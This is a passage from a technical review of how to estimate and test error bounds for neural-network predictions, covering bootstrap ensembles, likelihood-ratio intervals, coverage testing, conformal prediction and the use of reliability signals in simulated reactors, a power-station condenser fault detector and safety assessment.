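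1. Draw K examples at random from the K training examples, putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Train a network on this sample, and stop when its error on the missing examples starts to rise.
3. Repeat both steps 20 to 50 times. The average output of the networks is the prediction.
4. Calculate the variance of the networks' outputs at each input. This is the model variance, and its square root times a factor from Student's t distribution gives the confidence interval.
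5. For each training example, average only the networks that did not train on it, and take the residual from that average. Subtract the model variance from the squared residual to leave an estimate of the noise.
6. Train a small additional network to predict the noise variance from these estimates, using Nix and Weigend's loss. The model variance and the noise variance together give the prediction interval.

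Suppose five networks give 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 at a familiar input, and 4.1, 5.0, 6.2, 7.4 and 8.3 at an unfamiliar one. The average is 6.2 both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 1.71. Heskes doesn't divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of networks, as one would for independent measurements. The networks are all trained on data from the same records, so adding more of them gives no new information about the plant.

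The residuals in the fifth step serve the same purpose as the VI net's left-out examples, but they need no extra training runs. With 25 networks, each example is missing from the training data of about nine.

Heskes tested the method on 50 points from a wavy function on the interval from −1 to 1. He made the data thinnest in the middle, with an average of only two points between −0.2 and 0.2. The noise standard deviation varied between 0.07 and 0.16. He trained 25 networks with eight hidden units each and compared his method with a simpler one that used training residuals and ignored model uncertainty. On 1,000 new points, intervals meant to contain 68% of the measurements contained 65% with his method and 58% with the simpler one.

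He attributes most of this improvement to the left-out residuals. Including model uncertainty changed the shape of the band, which kept widening beyond the ends of the data and bulged in the thinly sampled middle. The simpler band stayed roughly constant outside the data. The coverage figures hardly reflect this advantage, because the new points were as rare in the middle as the training points and none lay beyond the ends. The noise estimate remained poor. The additional network had a single hidden unit and learned a step, which was far from the true variance between 0 and 0.5.

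Heskes acknowledges that the method's weak point is its assumption that the networks are right on average. If they all smooth over a sharp peak in the same way, their predictions there are similar but wrong, and the confidence interval is too narrow. The left-out residuals partly compensate for this in the prediction interval, but only if there are examples near the peak.

Engineers can resample the residuals instead of the examples. They keep the inputs, add randomly chosen residuals to the fitted values and retrain the network on the results. This confines the analysis to inputs that occurred, but Dybowski and Roberts point out that the method assumes the residuals don't depend on the inputs. In a plant whose noise grows with temperature, it would spread the noise evenly over all temperatures.

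### What each method costs

| Method | Networks trained | Main assumptions | Behaviour where data are missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearisation | 1, plus restarts to find the best fit | ample data, constant noise, a network that can match the true function | depends on the sensitivities; can level off |
| Bayesian | 1, with repeated calculation of the curvature | a suitable prior, posterior close to normal around one fit | the prior limits and largely sets the width |
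| Bootstrap | 20 to 50 | networks right on average | widens as far as the networks disagree |

Rivals and Personnaz considered the bootstrap a poor choice for networks because they assumed it would need about a hundred successful training runs. They conceded that resampling whole examples, unlike their own formula, remains valid when the noise varies with the input. A method that trains fewer networks can still take longer overall. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who let the noise vary, found that the Bayesian method took significantly longer to train than the bootstrap because it has to evaluate the curvature matrix.

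Linearisation works particularly poorly for networks that forecast several steps ahead. *Assessing the Predictions of Dynamic Neural Networks* warns that the intervals can then be far too optimistic, and uses the bootstrap instead. To reduce the computation the bootstrap needs, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes later proposed a method in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022). They start from a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained from different random weights, and add a modified bootstrap to account for the limited amount of data. In their simulations, this gave better confidence intervals than the ordinary ensemble.

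### Asking what else the network could have predicted

The same three researchers later returned to the question of which other networks fit the data equally well. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, introduced a method called DeepLR, and the journal version appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2025. For a new input x₀, it looks for every output c that the network could have given there while still explaining the training data well. The test statistic is

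T(c) = 2 × (log-likelihood of the best fit − log-likelihood of the best fit that gives c at x₀).

The 95% confidence interval contains every c for which T(c) is at most 3.84, the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

For the line y = wx, T(c) is 1,000 times the squared difference between c/x₀ and the fitted weight. The interval is therefore ±0.062 at x₀ = 1 and ±0.31 at x₀ = 5, exactly 1.96 times the standard error from linearisation. The methods differ when the log-likelihood isn't a parabola, as in most networks. Linearisation still gives an interval symmetric around the prediction, while DeepLR's can extend further on one side.

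Finding the best fit for every possible c would take too many training runs, so DeepLR approximates these fits. It copies the trained network twice and retrains both copies to keep their predictions at the training inputs, but one to give a higher value at x₀ and the other a lower value. It then mixes the outputs of the original and a copy in different proportions to produce the values of c in between, and tests each mixture against the limit of 3.84.

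In one experiment, the training data followed the curve 2x² with a gap between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2. The network's prediction in the gap was biased, and DeepLR's interval there was wide and strongly lopsided, which can compensate for such a bias. An ensemble of ten networks gave symmetric intervals around its biased prediction. In a second experiment, with two classes arranged as interlocking half-moons, DeepLR's intervals for the class probability ran from 0 to 1 far from the data. The ensemble's predictions remained almost certain in some of these regions because all its members extrapolated in the same direction.

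Sluijterman and colleagues also tested DeepLR on images. When a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones received a "1" turned by 90 degrees, the interval for the probability of a "1" ran from 0.05 to 1.00. In the experiment with photographs of planes and cars, the intervals were wide for unfamiliar objects but also for some ordinary planes and cars, and the researchers could only speculate about why. These experiments show intervals for selected inputs and don't establish how often the intervals contain the true value.

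The theory behind the value 3.84 rests on conditions that the researchers say they cannot prove in practice. It also requires that the network be able to represent the true function. Stronger regularisation narrows the intervals because it rules out more alternative networks. The designer's choice of penalty therefore affects the reported doubt, as the prior does in the Bayesian method.

The biggest obstacle is computing time, because each new input requires two more training runs, whereas a bootstrap ensemble can serve any number of inputs once it has been trained. DeepLR needs fewer training runs than Heskes's 25 networks only for up to 11 predictions. A plant that needed one prediction a minute would require 2,880 runs a day. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore suggest it for medicine or astrophysics, where a single prediction may justify the wait. *Credal Prediction Based on Relative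 Likelihood* (Löhr, 2025) also selects models by how well they explain the data compared with the best one, but it avoids retraining for every input by approximating the range of their predictions with a modified ensemble.

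## Do the bounds contain the truth as often as they claim?

An engineer can test an error bound by checking what share of measurements not used in training fall inside their prediction intervals. This share is called the coverage, and for 95% intervals it should be 95%. Coverage is lower than that when the intervals are too narrow and higher when they are wider than necessary. Kramer and colleagues did not measure coverage in their one-input simulation, but later researchers measured it for several of the methods that followed the VI net.

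### Coverage, width and chance

Coverage means little without the width of the intervals. An engineer could reach about 95% coverage by giving the whole range of the output as the interval for 19 predictions out of 20 and a single number for the twentieth, but none of these intervals would be useful. *Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines the best intervals as those with the smallest average width that still reach the stated coverage.

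Measured coverage also varies by chance. With n independent test measurements and a true coverage p, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.95 and n = 185, this is 1.6 percentage points, so the measured coverage is reliable only to about ±3 points. A correct method would miss about 9 of the 185 measurements on average, but it could easily miss 4 or 15, for a measured coverage of 98% or 92%. With 1,000 measurements the margin is ±1.4 points, and with 10,000 it is ±0.4.

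The same formula gives a margin of ±2.9 points for Heskes's bootstrap test. His method's coverage was 65% against a target of 68%, a gap that chance could barely explain. The simpler method's coverage was 58%, which is far too low for chance to explain.

This margin applies to one trained network. Different training data would have produced a different network and different intervals, and this can matter much more than the choice of test measurements. In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) fitted a straight line to 25 points and calculated 80% prediction intervals with the textbook formula, which is exact in this case. They measured the coverage on 500 test points and repeated the whole process 500 times. Coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. The limited number of test points explains only about ±3.5 percentage points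 of this. Most of the spread comes from the 25 training points, which sometimes lie close to a line by chance and make the noise look smaller than it is.

Confidence intervals are harder to test because they should contain the true average output, which nobody knows in a real plant. The true average is known in simulated data, but one simulated data set is not enough. For the line y = wx, the confidence interval contains the true average at every input if the interval for w contains the true weight, and only at x = 0 if it doesn't. The coverage measured on one data set is therefore practically 100% or 0%, even though the method is correct and succeeds on 95% of data sets.

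### Predicting the curl of paper

In 2000, Papadopoulos and colleagues complained that most work on confidence measures was ad hoc, and compared three methods on the same data. The first was maximum likelihood, which trains a variance output with Nix and Weigend's loss. The second was the approximate Bayesian method, which corrects the downward bias in that variance. They calculated model uncertainty by linearisation for both. The third was the bootstrap, with a separate network to estimate the noise.

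Their artificial data had five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and followed the function

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

The standard deviation of the noise varied with the inputs, from about 0.05 to about 2. Each of the three training sets had 120 examples. Set L had roughly twice the data density in the low-noise region as elsewhere, set H in the high-noise region, and set A in the average-noise region. Each test used 10,000 new examples, so chance variation in the test data has little effect on the results.

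The real data came from a paper mill. Curl, the tendency of a sheet to bend, is an important indicator of quality, but the mill can measure it only after production. The network predicted it from eight inputs. Of the 554 examples, 369 were for training and 185 for testing.

Papadopoulos and colleagues expected users to combine several networks, so they trained 100 networks, drew 100 random committees of 20 from them and averaged the results. For maximum likelihood and the Bayesian method, a committee's variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their predictions.

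The bootstrap's intervals covered more than 95% of the measurements on all four data sets, but the bootstrap and one version of the Bayesian method still came closest to 95% on sets L and A. Maximum likelihood did worse on those sets because it tends to underestimate the variance, which does the most harm where a noisy region has few examples. It did almost as well as the Bayesian method on set H, which has more examples in the noisy region. Those two methods also came closest to 95% on the curl data.

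Papadopoulos and colleagues thought a larger committee would probably improve the bootstrap, but considered 20 networks a realistic limit for industry. One reason for the bootstrap's over-coverage may be that each training example's left-out residual comes from only about seven of the 20 networks, whose average is less accurate than that of all 20.

The mill needs good coverage, but it also has to retrain its curl predictor regularly to keep up with conditions in the plant, which makes the slow Bayesian method less suitable. The bootstrap's test error was on average 2.5% lower than maximum likelihood's, so Papadopoulos and colleagues suggested that the bootstrap might be the better choice despite its slightly wide intervals.

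The evidence for this ranking is limited. On the curl data, a one-percentage-point difference in coverage is about two test measurements. Averaging over the 100 committees does not help, because they all share the same test data and draw on the same pool of networks. It removes only the chance variation in which 20 networks a committee contains.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Later comparisons include a book chapter by Yang, Kavli and colleagues (2002), *An Evaluation of Confidence Bound Estimation Methods for Neural Networks*, and *Point-Wise Confidence Interval Estimation by Neural Networks*, which compares Bayesian, Gaussian process and predictive error bars on real data from the calibration of a car's engine management system. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011) ran the broadest test of the 1990s methods, on 12 artificial and real case studies, in *Comprehensive Review of Neural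 Network-Based Prediction Intervals and New Advances*. They found that linearisation and the Bayesian method gave the best and most repeatable intervals. The bootstrap and Nix and Weigend's method took less computing time, and their interval widths responded better to changes in the data's uncertainty.

These two findings show why a single ranking is hard to establish. A method can score well overall while its intervals hardly change from one input to another, and such a method would do little to help an engineer decide which predictions to distrust. Khosravi and colleagues also combined the intervals from several methods, using an optimisation algorithm to minimise a loss based on the intervals. They report that the combined intervals were much better than those of any single method.

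Researchers also use the name "bootstrap" for different calculations. In *Evaluating the quality of uncertainty quantification enabled deep learning models*, Ries, Adams and colleagues generated 100 data sets from a curve with one input and noise with a standard deviation of 1, and left a block of inputs out of the training data. Their 90% bootstrap intervals covered far too few measurements, the opposite of what Papadopoulos and colleagues had found. This is probably because Ries and colleagues took their intervals from the spread of the networks' predictions, which reflects model uncertainty but not noise. Papadopoulos and colleagues had added a separate estimate of the noise.

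Ries and colleagues also tested a Bayesian network trained by sampling many sets of weights. Its intervals tended to cover more than 90%, and they became very wide in the block without training data. With 40 hidden units, their average width there was 27.4, more than eight times the 3.3 that the noise alone requires. Wide intervals are appropriate where there are no data, but the width also depended on the number of hidden units. A model with the correct equation built in had the right coverage and much narrower intervals.

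Newer methods have the same problem. *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning* describes recent intervals for deep networks as either invalid or overly conservative. It proposes another version of the bootstrap, which separates uncertainty due to the data from the randomness of the training algorithm.

### Right on average and wrong at every input

Papadopoulos and colleagues were dissatisfied with coverage as a measure because it responds only to the average size of the intervals. A useful confidence measure should also give narrower intervals to more accurate predictions.

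Suppose that a plant spends half its time in quiet running, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and half in rough running, where it is 0.3. The network predicts the true average perfectly but gives the same interval, ±0.49, everywhere. The interval covers practically every measurement in quiet running and 90% in rough running, so its overall coverage is about 95%.

| Interval | Coverage in quiet running | Coverage in rough running | Average coverage | Average half-width |
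| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.49 everywhere | 100% | 90% | 95% | 0.49 |
| ±0.20 when quiet, ±0.59 when rough | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.39 |

Marginal coverage is the average coverage over all inputs, and pointwise coverage is the coverage at each input. The constant interval has the right marginal coverage but the wrong pointwise coverage in both conditions. All its misses occur in rough running, where one measurement in ten falls outside the interval, twice the stated rate. The difference in average width hints at the problem, but seeing it requires a better interval for comparison.

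Papadopoulos's thesis, *Theoretical issues and practical considerations concerning confidence measures for multi-layer perceptrons* (2000), developed a test of local performance called classification of local uncertainty estimates and compared the three methods again. On the curl data, average coverage had barely distinguished a constant noise variance from one that depends on the inputs, but the local test indicated that the noise does vary. It also changed the ranking of the methods. The approximate Bayesian method was best in most cases, and the bootstrap, which had looked attractive for the mill, was worse than both other methods on data with varying noise. This conflicts with Khosravi and colleagues' finding that the bootstrap's interval widths respond well to uncertainty, though the two studies used different measures.

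### Repeating the experiment at every input

Sluijterman and colleagues argue that nobody can measure pointwise coverage with a single test set, because it usually contains at most one measurement at any given input. They propose a test with simulated data:

1. Choose a true function, a noise distribution and a distribution of inputs.
2. Generate one set of test inputs and keep it fixed for all the methods under comparison.
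3. Generate a new training set, train the network and calculate its intervals at the test inputs. Do this 100 times.
4. At each test input, calculate how often the 100 confidence intervals contain the true function, and how likely a new measurement is to fall inside the prediction intervals.
5. Average the squared difference between these coverages and the target over all test inputs, and report the result together with the average width.

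The last step computes a Brier score, which is zero only if coverage is right at every input. In the plant example, the constant interval's coverage is 5 percentage points too high in one half and 5 points too low in the other, so its score is 0.05² = 0.0025, even though its average coverage is correct.

They applied the test to a bootstrap of 50 networks that assumed constant noise, and to a version of Monte Carlo dropout, a newer method that switches off random hidden units during prediction and measures how much the output varies. In one simulation, the noise had standard deviation 0.1 + x². The bootstrap's average coverage was slightly closer to the 90% target than dropout's, so it would have done better on the usual test. But its Brier score was 0.011, ten times dropout's 0.0011. The square roots of these scores give the typical error in coverage at individual inputs, which was about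 10 percentage points for the bootstrap and 3 for dropout.

In another simulation, the noise was constant but few inputs lay near the middle of the range. On one data set, the 80% prediction intervals covered 75% of the test points with the bootstrap and 83% with dropout. Dropout's coverage was closer to 80%, but its confidence intervals became narrower in the middle, where data were scarce, when they should have become wider, as the bootstrap's did. The usual test, which averages coverage over all test points, hardly reflects such errors because few test points lie in a region that has few training points.

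Prediction intervals can also be about right when the noise estimate is too large and the estimate of model uncertainty is too small, because the two errors can cancel. With constant noise and evenly spread inputs, both methods' prediction intervals had close to the correct coverage. But their confidence intervals contained the true function in every simulation at some inputs and in almost none at others.

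Many researchers compare methods by likelihood instead of coverage, but likelihood depends on the accuracy of the predictions as well as the quality of the intervals. Suppose one network's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and it reports 0.8, while another's have a standard deviation of 2 and it reports 2. Nix and Weigend's loss, where lower is better, averages 0.56 for the first network and 1.19 for the second. The first scores better even though its 95% intervals cover only 88% of measurements, while the second's cover the intended 95%. An engineer might still prefer the first network, because widening its intervals by a quarter would correct them, but the score doesn't show that they are too narrow.

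A simulated plant may not behave like the real one, so Sluijterman and colleagues suggest fitting a model to real records, treating it as the truth and generating new measurements from it. When they tried this with Boston house prices, the average coverage of the 80% prediction intervals was close to 80% in most simulations. But at almost every individual input the intervals were too wide or too narrow, and their coverage was typically off by 16 to 18 percentage points. With enough records, an engineer can avoid simulation by dividing them into one test set and 100 separate training sets. This tests only prediction intervals, because the true function remains unknown.

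In classification, too, a case study co-authored by Blaser (2025) uses artificial data to examine six methods of estimating class probabilities and their uncertainty, including two kinds of network ensemble.

### Setting the width from fresh data

The methods of the 1990s calculate the width of an interval from assumptions about the noise and the network, and someone then has to check the coverage. Conformal prediction reverses the order and chooses the width that gives the right coverage on data the network has not seen. Dewolf (2021) treats it as one of four general classes of methods for prediction intervals, alongside Bayesian, ensemble and direct methods. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

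1. Divide the examples at random into a training set and a calibration set of n examples.
2. Train the network on the training set only.
3. Calculate a score for each calibration example, such as the absolute value of its residual.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new input, report the prediction ± q.

With 99 calibration examples, q is the 95th smallest residual. If that residual is 0.42, every interval is ±0.42.

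The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new measurement comes from the same conditions as the calibration examples, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all 100 residuals are sorted, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. For the same reason, the VI net's extrapolation threshold gives about one false alarm in K + 1 inputs. *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* (Ohn, 2026) states the general result that, with a target of 1 − α and n calibration examples, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

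The argument assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally likely. The noise need not be normal, and the network need not fit well, because a poor network has large residuals and so gets wide intervals. With fewer than 19 calibration examples, however, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and only an infinite interval guarantees 95%.

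The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new measurements. For one particular set of 99 examples, the true coverage usually lies between 90% and 98%. More calibration data narrow this range.

### Recalibrating an older error bound

An interval of the same width everywhere would discard what the VI net has learned about local accuracy. To keep this information, the engineer can change the score from the absolute residual to the absolute residual divided by the network's own error bound at that input. A score of 1 then means that the measurement lies exactly at the edge of the bound, and the engineer multiplies every bound by q.

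Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 such ratios is 1.3. Multiplying by 1.3 widens the single-measurement bounds in the two-unit example from 0.23 to 0.30 at x = 0 and from 0.90 to 1.17 at x = 2. If the original bounds had been too wide, as the bootstrap's were on the curl data, the factor would probably be below 1 and would narrow them. The same correction works for a learned standard deviation. The ±2σ intervals of Nix and Weigend's laser network covered only 88% of new readings. The correction would widen them enough to reach the target coverage, provided that the calibration readings resembled the later ones.

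Examples set aside for calibration can't be used to train the network. The simulated reactor had only 114 examples, and setting aside 99 of them would leave 15 to train a network with 75 units. Cross-conformal prediction reduces this loss by using each group of examples in turn for calibration, much as in cross-validation, but its formal guarantee is weaker. Contarino and colleagues tested 20 bootstrap and conformal algorithms on 11 data sets and found that the cross-conformal method generally best balanced interval quality against computing time.

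For each example, the VI net stores a residual from a network that did not train on that example. An engineer could divide each residual by the bound at its input and rank the ratios to find a correction factor without new data. This would be a useful check, but it would not have the full conformal guarantee, because the same residuals helped set the bounds.

### Where the guarantee stops

The conformal guarantee concerns marginal coverage. In the plant with quiet and rough running, the constant interval of ±0.49 already covers 95% on average, so recalibration would leave it almost unchanged. An engineer who knows about the two conditions can calibrate each one separately, which would give about ±0.20 for quiet running and ±0.59 for rough running. Each condition then needs at least 19 calibration examples, so data soon runs short if there are many conditions.

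Ohn notes that no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution of the data, and that a single threshold corrects errors only on average. His alternative, two-stage calibration, assumes that the distribution of the output changes smoothly with the inputs. It first constructs nested candidate intervals at each input. It then uses a second part of the data to estimate how often each candidate contains the measurements at nearby inputs, and bases the conformal score on this estimate.

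Ohn proves that the error in pointwise coverage then shrinks with the number of examples n, apart from a logarithmic factor, in proportion to

n^(−β/(2β + d)),

where d is the number of inputs and β describes how smooth the distribution is. He also shows that no method with reasonably small intervals can improve on this rate in general. For β = 1, the least smooth case in his theory, halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples with one input. With eight inputs, as in the curl data, it takes about 1,000 times as many.

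The other limit is that new data must resemble the calibration data. Suppose a catalyst ages, and for 20% of the following year the plant runs in conditions where the recalibrated intervals cover only 50% of the measurements instead of 95%. Coverage over the year is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, and the drop can't be detected from the calibration data. Ries and colleagues review earlier work in which several classification methods had adequate coverage on data like the training data but generally performed poorly once the data shifted.

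Random splitting can hide this problem in plant records. If readings arrive every minute, randomly chosen calibration examples are close neighbours of the training examples, so their residuals are smaller than next month's will be. Calibrating on a later period gives a more realistic factor, although the plant can still change after that.

Recalibration also does not make the VI net's bound widen for inputs far from the data, so the density check is still needed. The engineer can combine the two by fixing the density threshold first and then calibrating only on examples that pass it. If new data come from the same conditions as the calibration data, the 95% coverage then applies to the predictions that the density check accepts.

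## What could engineers do with a reliability signal in a plant?

Engineers can connect a density check and a calibrated bound to a controller or an alarm, or use them to decide whether to install a network. The signal matters most in control, because a controller acts on each prediction before anyone has looked at it.

### A controller that would push the wrong way

Kramer and colleagues tested the VI net on a simulated reactor from a 1986 paper on nonlinear control. Substance A flows into a stirred tank, stays there for about a minute and partly turns into the product R. The reaction releases heat and is reversible, so some of the R turns back into A. The controller has to keep R's concentration on target by adjusting the feed temperature. It is an internal model controller, which uses a model of the plant, in this case the network, to predict how each adjustment will change the product.

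The effect of temperature on such a reaction changes direction. In steady state, the share of A that leaves the tank as R is

k₁τ / (1 + k₁τ + k₋₁τ),

where k₁ and k₋₁ are the rate constants of the forward and reverse reactions and τ is the average time in the tank. Heating raises both constants, but it raises k₋₁ by a larger factor because the forward reaction releases heat. In a cool reactor, much of the A flows out before it can react, so a faster reaction gives more product. In a hot reactor, both reactions are fast, and the balance between them matters more. Heating shifts that balance back towards A.

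Suppose, for illustration, that k₁ and k₋₁ are 1.0 and 0.4 per minute at 400 K, 2.8 and 1.7 at 434 K, and 6.7 and 6.4 at 470 K. With one minute in the tank, the converted share is 42% at 400 K, 51% at 434 K and 48% at 470 K. In the simulated reactor, conversion peaks at a reactor temperature of 434 K.

Suppose the reactor is at 440 K and the concentration of R is slightly too low. A model trained on cooler conditions predicts that a warmer feed will raise the concentration, so the controller warms the feed. The concentration falls further, the controller warms the feed again, and the error keeps growing.

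The network's 13 inputs are the present feed temperature and the last six measurements of both feed temperature and product concentration. It needs this history because the product depends on what entered the tank over the last few minutes. Kramer and colleagues simulated 60 minutes of running, with a new random feed temperature between 370 K and 430 K every 30 seconds. This gave 120 readings. Since each example needs six earlier readings, they had 114 examples from which to build the 75-unit network.

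The error bounds for both outputs covered every training example, but this is weak evidence because a network with 76 weights per output can fit 114 examples closely. The more informative test used a second run, in which the reactor operated normally for 15 minutes before the nominal feed temperature began to rise by 1.5 K a minute.

| Minutes | Rise in nominal feed temperature | Predictions | Density (threshold 0.33) | Max-Act (threshold 0.5) |
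| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 to 22 | up to 10.5 K | still accurate | above threshold | above threshold |
| 22 to 30 | 10.5 to 22.5 K | inaccurate | below threshold | about 0.5 |
| after 30 | more than 22.5 K | inaccurate | below threshold | below threshold |

The density warning came at about the time the predictions failed, not before. Max-Act did not give a clear warning until eight minutes later, after 16 more readings. Kramer and colleagues explain that the process reached a region of sparse data before it left the area covered by the units. A simple limit on the nominal feed temperature would have been even slower. If that temperature started at 400 K, the middle of the training range, it would not have reached 430 K until minute 35.

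This was a single simulated run, with no controller acting on the predictions. A slow drift may also be an easy case. After a sudden jump in feed temperature, only one of the 13 inputs is unusual at first, so the density may take several readings to fall below its threshold.

### Telling a fault from an unfamiliar condition

The reactor network also predicts the reactor's temperature, as a check on the thermometer. To use this check, engineers need to know how large a discrepancy is normal under the present conditions and whether the network has enough data on those conditions. Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi (1998), in *An incipient fault detection system based on the probabilistic radial basis function network*, combined both kinds of information in a fault detector for the condenser of a Spanish coal-fired power station. They credit the VI net with the same two concepts but quantify them differently.

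A condenser turns the steam leaving the turbines back into water by passing it over tubes carrying cooling water. This creates a partial vacuum, and the lower the remaining pressure (the back pressure), the more energy the turbines extract from the steam. The network predicts the back pressure in millibars from the plant's load in megawatts and the temperature of the incoming cooling water. Its training data came from minute-by-minute records of normal operation.

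Training a network to recognise particular faults requires recorded examples of each one, which Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi describe as a serious bottleneck in practice. Their detector needs only records of normal running. But the model also learns how the operators run the plant, so a change in operating policy could look like a fault.

One RBF network with ten units predicts the back pressure. A second, also with ten units, is trained to make the recorded inputs as probable as possible, so it estimates the input density directly. It also stores a local variance of the residuals for each unit and averages these variances, weighted by the units' activations, whereas the VI net averages the units' confidence limits.

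Inputs with a density below 0.01 count as unfamiliar. Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi chose this value because 98% of the training inputs exceed it. A residual counts as large if it exceeds two local standard deviations. The detector raises an alarm only when the residual is large and the input is familiar:

| | Density above 0.01 | Density below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual within two standard deviations | normal running | unfamiliar condition |
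| Residual beyond two standard deviations | condenser alarm | unfamiliar condition, no condenser alarm |

The estimated standard deviation rises with load and water temperature. Warm water removes less heat and a high load sends more steam into the condenser, so the back pressure is harder to keep steady. A single limit wide enough for full load on a hot day would be too wide to catch small faults at low load on a cold day.

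Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi applied the detector to recordings of three situations:

- During normal running, the back pressure stayed within its limits throughout. The density fell below the threshold in one period, when the load was high and the water cold, a combination absent from the training data.
- During a fault in the condenser's vacuum system, the back pressure exceeded its limits while the density stayed above the threshold, so the detector correctly raised an alarm.
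- During a fault in the high-pressure turbine, the back pressure also exceeded its limits, but the density was below the threshold. The detector therefore did not blame the condenser.

The third case is too weak to support their conclusion that the density distinguishes faults inside the condenser from faults outside it. A turbine fault can produce an unusual combination of load and water temperature, but so can the weather, as the first case shows. If the vacuum system failed on a cold day at high load, the detector would suppress a genuine condenser alarm. The rule avoids some false alarms but misses faults that occur in unfamiliar conditions.

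This is better evidence than the reactor simulation because the faults were real, but Muñoz and Sanz-Bobi plot only one episode of each kind. They don't report how long detection took or how often the detector raised false alarms over months of running.

They recommend adding the cold-water records to the training set. This would shrink the unfamiliar region, but only if someone first confirms that the condenser was healthy at the time. Otherwise, retraining could teach the network to treat a developing fault as normal.

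### What an assessor would ask for

In a safety-related role, a network also has to satisfy an independent assessor. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial installations, had methods for assessing ordinary software, but they did not cover neural networks, so it commissioned a three-year project from Aston University. Paven (1996) developed the first guidelines and Fischer (1997) extended them, in separate theses both titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*.

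An assessor of ordinary software can compare the program with a detailed specification of what it should compute. For a network, no such specification exists, because engineers use a network precisely when they don't know the exact function. Paven therefore makes error estimates part of the requirements at each stage of a project:

- The specification should state the largest acceptable error bounds, which may differ between operating conditions. In Paven's example, the bounds may not exceed 1% of the predicted value above 100 °C, or 5% elsewhere.
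- A network that predicts quantities should return an error bound with each prediction. If the method for calculating the bounds is biased, the network should also return the density of the training data, so that users can tell when to disregard the bounds. A classifier should be able to answer "I do not know", unless the application needs an immediate decision.
- Tests should check both the coverage of the bounds and their width.
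- In operation, the engineers should monitor whether the density of the inputs stays roughly constant, whether measurements fall within the bounds as often as specified, and whether the residuals develop a trend.

The last requirement covers changes that the bounds don't reflect, such as wear. The residuals may drift in one direction for weeks while every input remains familiar. For the same reason, Paven advises against copying a trained network to another plant without checking that conditions there are the same.

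An assessor can check the width of a bound at far more inputs than the records contain, because the width doesn't depend on a measured output. Paven proposes generating new inputs around each recorded one by finding its nearest neighbours, calculating their average spacing in each variable, and adding random shifts with a standard deviation of half that spacing. The assessor then checks that every bound stays within the specified width. This can reveal a condition between the records where the bound is unacceptably wide, but a narrow bound may still be wrong.

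Paven tried the guidelines on two projects. One was a system for detecting sleep disorders, developed by Oxford University with Oxford Instruments. It was already on its way to market, but it had no real novelty detection to prevent extrapolation, and its specification set no numerical target for accuracy. The developers had also collected data with different recording devices without testing how much the devices differed. Paven notes that error bounds don't account for variation missing from the training data. The other project, an early-stage system for setting the ignition timing of engines, had no numerical target either.

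### From an error bound to a failure rate

A safety case is a documented argument that an installation is, and will remain, acceptably safe. IEC 1508, the draft standard that both theses use, defines four safety integrity levels by the probability that a safety function fails when needed. At level 1 this probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. It falls by a factor of ten with each level, to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4.

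To obtain such a number for a network, Paven defines an undetected failure as a case in which the true value is dangerous but the whole error bound lies in the safe range. If the bound touches the dangerous range, this counts as a warning. For example, if a reactor must stay below 450 K and the predicted temperature is 440 K with a standard deviation of 4 K, the bound of two standard deviations runs from 432 K to 448 K and there is no warning. If the errors are normally distributed, the true temperature still has a 0.6% chance of exceeding 450 K. Averaging this probability over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the overall rate of undetected failures. Fischer suggests estimating the average by random sampling, because exact integration over many inputs would take too long.

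The integrity levels, however, are defined by the share of dangerous readings that the network misses, not by this rate. Suppose that the plant spends 0.5% of its time in the condition above and another 0.5% with a predicted temperature of 455 K, again with a standard deviation of 4 K. In the second condition the bound starts at 447 K and always triggers a warning, and the reactor is too hot 89% of the time. For the rest of the year the reactor is far below the limit. The rate of undetected failures is 0.005 × 0.0062, or about 3 in 100,000, which looks like level 4, but it is low mainly because the reactor is rarely in danger. Of every 100,000 readings, about 450 are dangerous, and the network misses about 3 of those, or 0.7%, which corresponds to level 2.

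The result also depends heavily on the estimated size of the error. If the true standard deviation in the first condition is 5 K instead of 4 K, the probability of an undetected failure there rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. Coverage tests on a few hundred measurements can hardly detect such errors in the tails of the distribution.

Fischer acknowledges that no method for calculating error bounds accounts for missing, conflicting and very noisy training data together, but argues that engineers can deal with these problems beforehand. He concludes that the resulting probability takes all the sources of hazard into account and has a better foundation than the estimates for traditional software. This goes too far, because the probability is an average weighted by a model of the input density, so conditions that never occurred in the records contribute almost nothing, however dangerous they are. Fischer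 lists a calculation for an industrial example as future work and asks whether a single failure rate oversimplifies the problem.

### Patents and products

Companies also designed systems that act on a reliability signal. In October 1996, Keeler, Hartman and Ferguson of Pavilion Technologies filed a patent application that includes a "validity model". This model rates an output's reliability by the number of training points in its region of the data, much as the VI net's density does. A decision processor combines the rating with an estimate of the output's uncertainty.

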